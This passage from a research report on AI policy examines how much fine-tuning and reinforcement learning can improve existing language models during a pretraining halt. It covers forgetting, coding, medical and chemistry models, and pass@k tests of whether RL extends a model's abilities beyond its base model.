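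The sum runs over the possible answers. In this example it comes to 0.36 for RL and 2.3 for supervised fine-tuning. The larger shift also changes how the model behaves on other tasks. Huan and colleagues asked their mathematics models to write a resignation email. Supervised fine-tuning had changed the model's preferences at 158 tokens, compared with 14 for RL, and words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" appeared where they did not belong in the supervised model's output.

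Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this explanation in *RL's Razor* by training models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then measuring their performance on unrelated tests. With RL, the old skills stayed nearly constant as the new one improved, whereas with supervised fine-tuning the old skills declined.

Forgetting tracks how far a model's outputs move from the original model's more closely than how far its weights move, although people often summarise the finding as RL moving the weights less. In a small image-recognition network that could be trained many times, KL divergence between the two models' outputs on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. When the small network was given supervised fine-tuning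 on the correct answers closest to its existing behaviour, it forgot even less than with RL. So the advantage comes from the data, and a developer can get it without RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly finds that supervised fine-tuning causes less forgetting when the model keeps producing new training answers as it learns.

Work from 2026 supports the finding that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but casts doubt on whether KL divergence fully explains the difference. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used RL to train robot-control models on a series of tasks with little forgetting, and found that switching to supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a small model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and that KL divergence did not fully predict the damage.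 In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods shifted a model's outputs by almost the same amount, on a measure other than KL divergence, but the model retained 83% of its earlier performance with one method and 95% with the other.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer the most serious challenge in *RL Forgets!*. They argue that earlier studies understated forgetting by using very narrow tasks or old datasets, which the models may have seen in pretraining. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in succession, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and RL caused substantial forgetting. Their explanation is that KL divergence on the new task poorly predicts changes in behaviour on an old one unless the two tasks are similar. In the bug example, training that only slightly changes how the model fixes bugs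 could still greatly change how it reads a chart.

Developers can reduce this problem by continuing to train the model on its old skills. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on all its main RL environments together, partly to prevent losses on individual tasks, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It moved software engineering to a separate stage because those rollouts are slow. Nvidia's earlier *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training on mathematics, code and software engineering one after another, and argues that this causes little forgetting because all of them reward accurate answers. It expects problems when rewards conflict, for example when one task favours short answers and another favours detailed reasoning. A laboratory under a halt could therefore keep adding skills to an old model, but it would have to keep using some of its compute to train the skills the model already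 had.

### Coding practice in a much larger model

The largest model in these experiments is Kimi K2.7 Code, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained it with RL on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model had to change an existing program in 1,000 of the tasks and produce something using the command line in the other 700.

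The reward is the fraction of hidden checks that the model's work passes. In the program-changing tasks, the reward is zero if the model breaks anything that worked before, so a model that satisfies all 12 new requirements but fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour gets nothing. Partial credit matters because in RL the model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If the reward were pass or fail and the model had a 5% chance of success, eight attempts would all fail about two-thirds of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them.

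The model improved on all six outside tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Each SWE-Marathon task involves building a complete system, which could take a human expert up to 400 hours, and nothing in the training was on that scale. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, so the rise from 5% to 25% means four more successes. But the combined gains across the tests are too large to explain by chance.

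By the counting rule, this training took less than 10²¹ FLOP, about a twenty-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even if every rollout filled the model's context window. The team trained only a small set of additional weights that modify the model's behaviour, and left the original weights unchanged.

Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training to find out what it had learned. Before training, its failed attempts on DeepSWE usually came close, with the median one passing 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, while the trained model met the full specification. In another, the trained model had to write a decompression program without a reference program to check it against, so it first wrote a compressor to produce test files. The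 team concludes that the model learned habits of finishing and checking its work more than new knowledge about software.

Such habits could be useful in law or medicine, but all six tests involve coding or command-line work. The team also has an interest in showing that the training tasks work well, because it works for Surge AI, the company that built them.

Some evidence suggests that agents' working habits carry over from one field to another. Mehta and colleagues cite the company's earlier paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), in which training on long office tasks with no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. This result does not establish that coding practice would improve office work, because the transfer was into coding, but the two kinds of work evidently have something in common.

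### What does not transfer

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer to fields further from mathematics and code. They compared 18 open models before and after RL. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other fields.

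Because developers had trained those models in many different ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy questions, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to different patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and code proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may require the model to interpret a long document or weigh conflicting evidence.

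Training on bug fixes also will not teach a model new facts, such as those of a recent court ruling. Skills can fail to transfer even between programming tasks. For example, Epoch AI found that progress on WeirdML did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived.

It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier models, because small open models may exaggerate both forgetting and transfer. Shenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that larger models with more pretraining keep their old skills better, and frontier developers mix many subjects in RL instead of training on one. Transfer may look larger in small models because many start out unable to answer in the required format. Llama's formatting problems made its gains in bug fixing and mathematics look larger, whereas a frontier model would already have learned to format its answers. It would also have had extensive RL on code, so another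 round might improve its other skills less than the first round did for Llama.

The Kimi experiment avoids some of these problems because the model was large and already specialised in code, but it did not test transfer to other subjects. The evidence that an existing frontier model could improve further at coding is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on code alone would make it better at everything.

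### Why coding matters under a halt

Even if training on coding did little for other skills, coding would be an important exception to a halt on pretraining. *Nemotron-Cascade* calls software engineering one of the most important applications of language models, so laboratories would have a commercial reason to keep training for it. Software engineering also suits RL unusually well, because tests can grade attempts automatically and GitHub has millions of past problems.

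Programming is also part of building AI. Developers need software to filter training text, divide calculations among thousands of chips, and run the environments and graders used in RL. A model that writes this software better could help its developer produce more RL tasks and use its existing chips more efficiently during the halt. It could also help prepare better methods for the first pretraining run afterwards. That would add to the overhang, the unused means of progress that build up during a limit and allow a rapid jump when it ends.

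It is uncertain how large this effect would be. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 3 and SWE-Marathon involve machine learning, but better scores do not measure how much faster a laboratory would make discoveries. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and find the compute to run them, and a halt would rule out the largest pretraining experiments.

It would be difficult to allow reinforcement learning on coding tasks for customers while preventing the resulting skills from being used in AI development. The Kimi model learned to test a compression program carefully even though its training included no such programs, and the same habit would be useful for checking the code used to train its successor.

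## Medical and scientific fine-tuning of general models

Fine-tuning for medicine or science is easier to defend as an exception to a halt than fine-tuning for programming, because the benefits are clearer and skill in these fields does less to speed up AI development. Training a general model on one of these fields usually improves its performance there, sometimes greatly, and tends to leave its other abilities unchanged or slightly worse. The effect of training the same weights on many such fields is less clear.

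### Turning Gemma into a medical model

MedGemma is Google's medical adaptation of two open general models, the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Google published the data, method and scores in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025).

The main 27B version of MedGemma reads only text and had no extra pretraining. Google repeated Gemma 3's post-training recipe with about 400,000 medical questions added. Half came from existing collections, such as American and Indian medical exams, and a larger model wrote the other half. The larger model also answered the questions, and MedGemma learned to reproduce those answers and the probabilities the larger model assigned to alternative tokens, a technique called distillation. Google then trained MedGemma with RL.

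| Test | Content | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical exam questions | 74.9 | 87.7 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical exam questions | 62.6 | 74.2 |
| PubMedQA | Questions on research abstracts | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MedXpertQA | Medical questions from a source not used in training | 15.7 | 25.7 |
| AgentClinic-MIMIC | Diagnosing simulated patients | 35.2 | 46.0 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 67.5 | 60.2 |
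| Global MMLU Lite | General knowledge in many languages | 75.1 | 74.5 |

The first three tests overstate MedGemma's medical ability, because it had trained on other questions from the same collections and Google gave it extra computation when answering. Google does not list this extra computation for Gemma. The gains on MedXpertQA and the simulated patients are better evidence of medical ability, because Google took no training data from either test.

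Google describes the losses on general tests as minor, which is fair for Global MMLU Lite. On MMLU Pro, however, the 7.3-point drop means nearly 900 more wrong answers out of 12,032 questions. Some of that drop may come from differences in how Google ran the test, since it took Gemma's general scores from earlier reports. Neither case shows any sign that medical training made the model better at anything else.

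The method would also work less well for a laboratory's best model. MedGemma learned from a larger model that had more medical knowledge. Under a halt, a frontier model would have no stronger model to learn from, so its developer would need answers from physicians or problems whose answers a program can check.

Google also trained the 4B version on medical images. It first trained the model's image encoder on more than 33 million medical images with text. It then resumed pretraining from Gemma's existing weights, with medical images making up 10% of the mixture, a step that a ban on all further pretraining would rule out. Finally, it used RL on medical images. The model's accuracy at grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina rose from 14.4% to 64.9%, compared with 27.7% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model also improved on chest X-rays from collections it had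 not trained on.

### Medical models against their own base models

Many earlier medical models had shown little real improvement. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve medical language models, two of which also handled images, with the general models their developers had started from. The developers had mostly used continued pretraining on medical text, much of it from research articles.

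Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately. A prompt that suits the medical model can make its base model look worse than it is. They also tested whether each difference could be due to chance. On questions about patients' clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models did significantly better than their base models in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. The team then fine-tuned each medical model and its base model on the individual tests. The medical language models did better by an average of only 1.6% on questions of medical knowledge and showed no significant advantage on clinical notes.

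The likely explanation is that the general models had already been trained on much of the same medical text. Google added no medical text when it resumed pretraining the 4B Gemma model, because it similarly judged that the original mixture was already large and general.

The models in that study were built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and other older systems, and newer comparisons are more favourable to medical fine-tuning. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six newer medical models, including MedGemma, and found gains over their general counterparts on most of its health datasets. One of those comparisons is unfair because it sets Baichuan-M2, a reasoning model, against a general model without reasoning training. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average score on medical questions from 74.7% to 81.0%, and larger models generally gained more than smaller ones. *Understanding the Effects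 of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) also found that fine-tuning usually helps on medical tests.

These gains do not always reflect a better grasp of medicine. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist words. An analysis of the models' internal components suggested that fine-tuning changed how strongly the model used its existing knowledge without reorganising that knowledge.

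Some researchers now leave medical models out of their comparisons. *MedTextWeaver* (2026) excludes them on the grounds that the best general models consistently do better, and cites a comparison in which GPT-4 outperformed two medical models with 7 billion parameters. That result mostly reflects the difference in size. It gives a hospital a reason to use the larger general model, but it doesn't show whether medical training would improve that model.

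### A chemistry model made with RL

The chemistry model ether0 shows more clearly what RL can do in a science. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, started from Mistral Small, an open general model with 24 billion parameters, and did no further pretraining on chemistry (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, 2025).

The team assembled 640,730 problems, all of which have a molecule or a reaction as the answer. The model writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents them as text. Suppose a problem asks for a molecule with the formula C₂H₆O. The model could answer CCO, which is ethanol, or COC, which is dimethyl ether. A program counts the atoms and accepts either. The reward multiplies two scores:

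reward = format (1 if the answer follows the required layout, otherwise 0) × accuracy (1 if it solves the problem, otherwise 0)

A correct molecule in the wrong place therefore gets no credit. For part of the training, one group of tasks also gave half credit for a molecule that had the right formula but failed another requirement.

Other problems are harder to grade. If the task is to make a molecule more soluble, a second AI model predicts the solubility of the proposed molecule. If the task is to propose a way of making a molecule, the grading program checks that every ingredient is on sale and uses another model to predict what the reaction would produce. For properties that no program can predict reliably, such as scent, the model being trained answers multiple-choice questions whose correct answers come from experiments. It sometimes found answers that passed these checks but contained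 chemically undesirable structures, so the team filtered them out and later added a reward for better molecules.

Training had four stages:

1. Mistral Small learned from 14,021 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, shortened to save computation. Many of the answers were wrong, since R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks, but the examples taught the model to reason about molecules.
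2. The team used RL to train seven specialist copies, each on one task or a group of related tasks.
3. It fine-tuned a single model on the earlier examples and 186,010 responses collected from the specialists' training.
4. It trained that model on all the tasks together with RL, using 384 Nvidia H100 chips for four days.

If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the last stage took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/500 of the compute estimated for GPT-4's pretraining.

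ether0 outperformed every general model in the comparison, including o1, on all the tasks with open answers. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. It also predicted the products of chemical reactions with 70% accuracy after seeing 46,000 examples, compared with 64.1% for a specialised program trained on nearly 480,000. The test favours ether0 a little, because the questions came from the same collection as its training data. But when the team retrained the specialised program on ether0's smaller collection, it stayed below 30%. Broad pretraining seems to have made the model much quicker to learn chemistry, which would make existing frontier models valuable starting points during a halt.

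According to Narayanan and colleagues, the intensive RL removed Mistral Small's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They also left out training in using software tools, and do not expect ether0 to do well even in inorganic chemistry, for example at generating crystal structures. Mixing in general data might have prevented some of the damage, as it has in other experiments, but the team wanted a chemistry model and had little reason to preserve its other abilities.

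### A life-science version of GPT-5.5

OpenAI has done something similar with a frontier model. It released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026 and an update in June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company "incrementally trained" the update from GPT-5.5 on life-science data. OpenAI does not disclose how much data it used or whether the training was supervised learning or RL.

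OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the two models on the company's own tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% | 27.5% | −7.2% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 20.4% | 21.6% | −31% |
| Laboratory protocols | 55.8% | 63.2% | −5.3% |

The new model used fewer tokens, so longer reasoning cannot explain its higher scores. But the gains are much smaller than MedGemma's or ether0's, and the 1.2-point gain in genomics could be chance unless the test is very large. OpenAI also trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 might refuse, so some of the improvement could come from fewer refusals.

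The first GPT-Rosalind had a modest lead too. It scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, against 0.732 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. It also beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in another set of research tasks.

OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology but gives no general test scores. It found that the model's cybersecurity skills were no better. It did not reassess whether the model could help improve AI, reasoning that the added biology data was unrelated to that ability. That assumption is sensible for one round of biology training, but a regulator could not rely on it to show that the effects stayed narrow, especially after many rounds.

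### New knowledge, better reasoning and familiar formats

A higher score in medicine or chemistry can come from three different changes, and they have different implications for a halt.

Continued pretraining can add knowledge, as in MedGemma's results on retinal photographs, although RL on the same kinds of images also contributed. This knowledge is useful but narrow, because learning to recognise eye disease doesn't teach a model contract law. Continued pretraining could raise general capability if the new text covered enough subjects, but it would then effectively be ordinary pretraining.

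RL on problems with checkable answers can improve reasoning, which has more potential to carry over to other fields. Narayanan and colleagues counted how often ether0 checked its work, backtracked after a mistake, or broke a problem into parts. These behaviors became more common on some tasks, such as finding a molecule with a given formula, and a version trained without written reasoning did much worse on those tasks. Checking and backtracking would be useful in almost any field. On other tasks, such as changing a molecule's solubility, ether0 improved without using these behaviors more, and reasoning brought no clear benefit. The model had probably learned patterns specific to those tasks.

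Google also used RL to train MedGemma 27B to answer questions about health records, which raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 93.6%. The largest gains came on questions that required combining several related entries. But the records were synthetic, and a program had generated the training and test questions from the same 42 types, so the model may have mostly learned to handle those types.

Adapting to a test's format matters least of the three for general capability, though it can produce the largest score increases. Google fine-tuned MedGemma 4B to classify tissue images from a collection it had not seen, and its score rose from 32.8 to 94.5 after one pass through the data. The model had already been trained on more than 32 million tissue images, so much of the increase probably came from learning how images in this collection are labeled, although the model may also have learned new visual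 distinctions. Evaluators can limit this effect by using questions in several formats.

Of the three, better reasoning is the most likely way for training in a single field to raise general capability, but the evidence that it does so is weak. In controlled experiments by Hu and colleagues, training on mathematics and code did not help with medicine, law or finance. The ether0 model lost general skills even as its reasoning about molecules improved.

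### The case for an exemption

The argument for exempting this work is that it is beneficial and its effects are narrow. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) points out that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from target discovery to approval in the United States, and argues that better choices early on improve every later stage. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells the model, but the argument is plausible. Drug companies such as Amgen and Moderna are already customers. However, faster early research would shorten only part of the process, because new drugs would still need clinical trials.

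During a halt without an exemption, researchers could still use GPT-5.5 with scientific databases and software. They would lose the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which is a few percentage points on OpenAI's tests, and whatever later rounds of training might have added. General models may also be capable of more scientific work than their developers have tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general models designing proteins through reasoning and code, and reports laboratory evidence of binding to five targets.

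The larger gains came from much smaller models. MedGemma 4B outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and it is small enough to run locally in a hospital. An exemption limited to models well below the frontier would keep these benefits without allowing further training of the most capable models.

Exempting life science from a halt would also be risky, because developers could keep improving frontier models in one of the fields where misuse could do the most harm. The knowledge that helps a scientist design a treatment can also help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI classes GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its framework for severe risks, and gives access only to organisations it has approved.

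### Whether many narrow runs add up

A laboratory under a halt might train one model on medicine, then on chemistry, law, finance and engineering. Each run might qualify as narrow, but together they could make the model much more capable overall.

Fine-tuning a model in several fields can make it better at most of the work its customers want, even if training in one field doesn't help with any other. For example, if each run adds 10 points in its own field and takes 1 point away from every other field, then after five runs in different fields, each trained field is 6 points higher (10 gained and 4 lost) and an untrained field is 5 points lower. If each run instead adds 1 point to every other field, the trained fields gain 14 points and the untrained one gains 5, so the model also becomes more capable at things nobody trained it to do.

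The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why small side effects matter more as runs accumulate. MedGemma's drop on MMLU Pro would be tolerable after one run but serious if it recurred after every run.

ether0 provides a small test of accumulation within one science. When the team combined the seven specialists into a single model, performance fell on some tasks, including changing solubility and designing molecules with particular chemical groups. The final round of RL on all the tasks recovered the losses, and the combined model matched or exceeded each specialist. So one model could hold all seven sets of skills. But the experiment covered only molecules and reactions, and the model lost its general skills along the way, so it is weak evidence about combining medicine with law.

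Evidence from more varied tasks is mixed. Luo and colleagues trained models on five tasks in succession, and the models forgot a good deal, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models improved on most benchmarks after RL on many subjects. That RL resembles a large collection of domain-specific training runs, but the companies' results do not show how much of the improvement came from covering more subjects and how much came from transfer between them.

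A direct test would be to train copies of one model on two, four, eight and sixteen fields, using the same total computation for each copy, and then test them all on fields outside all of their training. If scores on those fields rose with the number of training fields, domain runs would amount to general training in the strongest sense. If scores stayed flat, the main concern would be how many fields the developer could cover.

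OpenAI may not have accumulated domain training in this way so far. It built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-5.5 and published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) in October, after releasing GPT-6. The names suggest that the company starts again from each new general model. A halt on pretraining would end the supply of new base models, giving OpenAI a stronger reason to keep training the same one.

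A rule could try to prevent accumulation by requiring every medical or scientific version to start from the same frozen general model. The laboratory would then have a separate set of weights for each field. But ether0's developers combined seven separate models by training another model on their answers, so the rule would also have to forbid a laboratory from training its general model on its specialized models' answers.

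## Tests of whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

If RL only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, a halt on pretraining alone would limit how capable the model can become. That account of RL would fit Pachocki's view that later methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Researchers test it by giving a base model many attempts at each problem and checking whether it ever solves the ones that its RL-trained version solves.

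On ordinary mathematics and programming problems, RL has added few solutions that small open models could not already find in hundreds of attempts. It has added more on tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways. Even if RL were limited to problems the base model could already solve in hundreds of attempts, a laboratory could still improve the model a lot, because models usually solve far fewer problems on the first attempt.

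### Counting successes over many attempts

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, on that problem. Researchers average each score over all the problems in a test.

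RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the model much better at one but makes it give up the approach that occasionally solved the other:

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Someone who asks each question once would much prefer the RL-trained model, even though it can solve only one of the two problems and the base model can solve both.

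### The case for a ceiling

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

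The team also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
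| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as likely as before to solve a new problem on its first attempt, but the share of new problems it could solve within 256 attempts had fallen by 5 percentage points. Some of this loss may come from the small training set. After step 150, the model gained 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on new ones, which suggests that it was partly memorising.

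On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the RL-trained model's answers were likely outputs of the base model, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that RL makes a model use good lines of reasoning more often without giving it new ones.

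Other experiments support this. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RL on a single problem can substantially improve a model's mathematics, although the model learns almost nothing new from one problem. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29 school mathematics problems after RL that it had previously got wrong. The original model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

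RL has this limitation because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that those are the problems that would most extend its abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses occur when a model usually takes a wrong approach to a problem and rarely takes a right one, because training can commit it to the wrong approach before it ever samples the right one.

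Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems the base model could solve. During a halt, every laboratory except the leading one could extend its models' abilities this way.

### How much is lucky guessing

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and over hundreds of attempts this happens often. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one in 1,024 attempts. A base model gives more varied answers than an RL-trained one, so it makes more distinct guesses.

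Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an extreme example. One of their tests, on probability, has only 30 different answers, and a 7B model solved every problem in it when given 8,192 attempts. They propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the results were:

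| Model | Solved at least 20% of the time | Solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After a standard form of RL | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After RL designed to keep answers varied | 33.6% | 23.3% |

By this measure, RL helped a great deal. But the measure excludes rare successes even when the reasoning behind them is sound, so it tests something different.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted rare successes only if the reasoning was correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version on several mathematics tests. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the RL-trained version when only the answer mattered, but stayed clearly behind at up to 1,024 attempts when the reasoning also had to be correct. The AIME 2025 result is more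 convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. RL made less difference on two easier tests, where the base model soon found correct solutions. It made no difference on Minerva.

Their method relies on another AI model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. The team had this model check each solution several times and reviewed some of its decisions by hand, but it could still misjudge difficult proofs. It might also rate an RL-trained model's solutions too highly because they tend to be tidier.

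Human checks suggest that guessing is a smaller problem. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that most of the correct answers in a random sample came from sound reasoning.

Yue and colleagues also found that base models caught up with their RL-trained versions in programming, where guessing cannot explain the results because a solution has to pass a set of tests. So although guessing inflates the base models' scores on questions with short numerical answers, perhaps considerably at 1,000 attempts, it does not account for the whole pattern.

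### Longer training on more varied problems

Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) challenged the idea of a ceiling by training for much longer and on more kinds of problems. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of RL steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles, including puzzles that the original model found very hard. They concluded that prolonged RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

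*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On one graph-colouring puzzle, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the original. After 2,048 attempts, both had solved every example. The original model already had this apparently new skill but seldom used it successfully.

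On three other types of puzzle, the ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts tested, so RL did add something there. But the model also lost some abilities. In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it scored 28% on the first attempt, against 4% for the original model, yet after 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the original 40%. Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the original never solved and failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once.

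The test had room for larger gains, since the original model never solved 841 of the questions. Some of these were factual questions, though, and practice on puzzles would not teach a model the missing facts. Two RL-trained models with 14 billion parameters had smaller losses. Each lost 23 questions, while one gained 8 and the other gained 16. Larger models might lose less, but the developers of these two had also trained them differently.

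Many popular tests leave RL little room to show new abilities. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that open base models already solve nearly every problem in AIME 2024 and another common mathematics test when given 1,024 attempts, so an RL-trained model given as many attempts can only match the base model or do worse.

ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tried to restart it by raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512, which makes rare successes much easier to find. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, 16 rollouts have a 3% chance of including a success, and 512 have a 64% chance.

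| Training after step 3,000 | Time on 64 chips | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts per problem | 134 hours | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 174 hours | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The gains are small and were measured on first attempts, so they do not show that the model can solve problems it previously could not. They do suggest that some of the apparent limits of RL come from how developers run it.

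### When reinforcement learning adds new abilities

It is hard to tell whether RL has taught an ordinary language model something new, because nobody knows exactly what was in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models (100 million parameters) entirely on program-generated arithmetic word problems. A typical problem gives the numbers of some animals in a zoo and asks the model to work out another number. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 operations to solve. The team counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

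They then trained copies of the model with RL on problems of different difficulty. On problems with up to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems longer than those in pretraining. This training also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training directly on the hardest problems worked less well, because the model had too few successes to learn from.

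Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of pretraining data that used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the share was zero or 0.1%, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting. When it was 1%, made up only of the simplest problems, RL enabled the model to solve problems of up to 20 operations there.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar result. When a model had already learned the separate skills a task required, RL taught it to combine them, and the trained model's lead over the starting model grew with the number of attempts. When the model had instead memorised the combined task through supervised fine-tuning, the starting model caught up within 32 attempts.

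These experiments help reconcile the two sides. RL adds little on problems like those in pretraining, because the model can already solve most of them with enough attempts, or on problems for which the model lacks the necessary basic skills. It can extend a model's abilities on problems in between, where the model has these skills and sometimes combines them successfully. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, describes this as the current consensus.

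A frontier model's training data probably includes at least simple examples from most established fields, so RL would have a lot to build on during a halt. The range of useful problems would also shift as the model improved. Once it could reliably solve problems with 14 operations, the laboratory might be able to train it on problems with 18. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating this process, but how far it could go in a large model trained on ordinary text is unknown.

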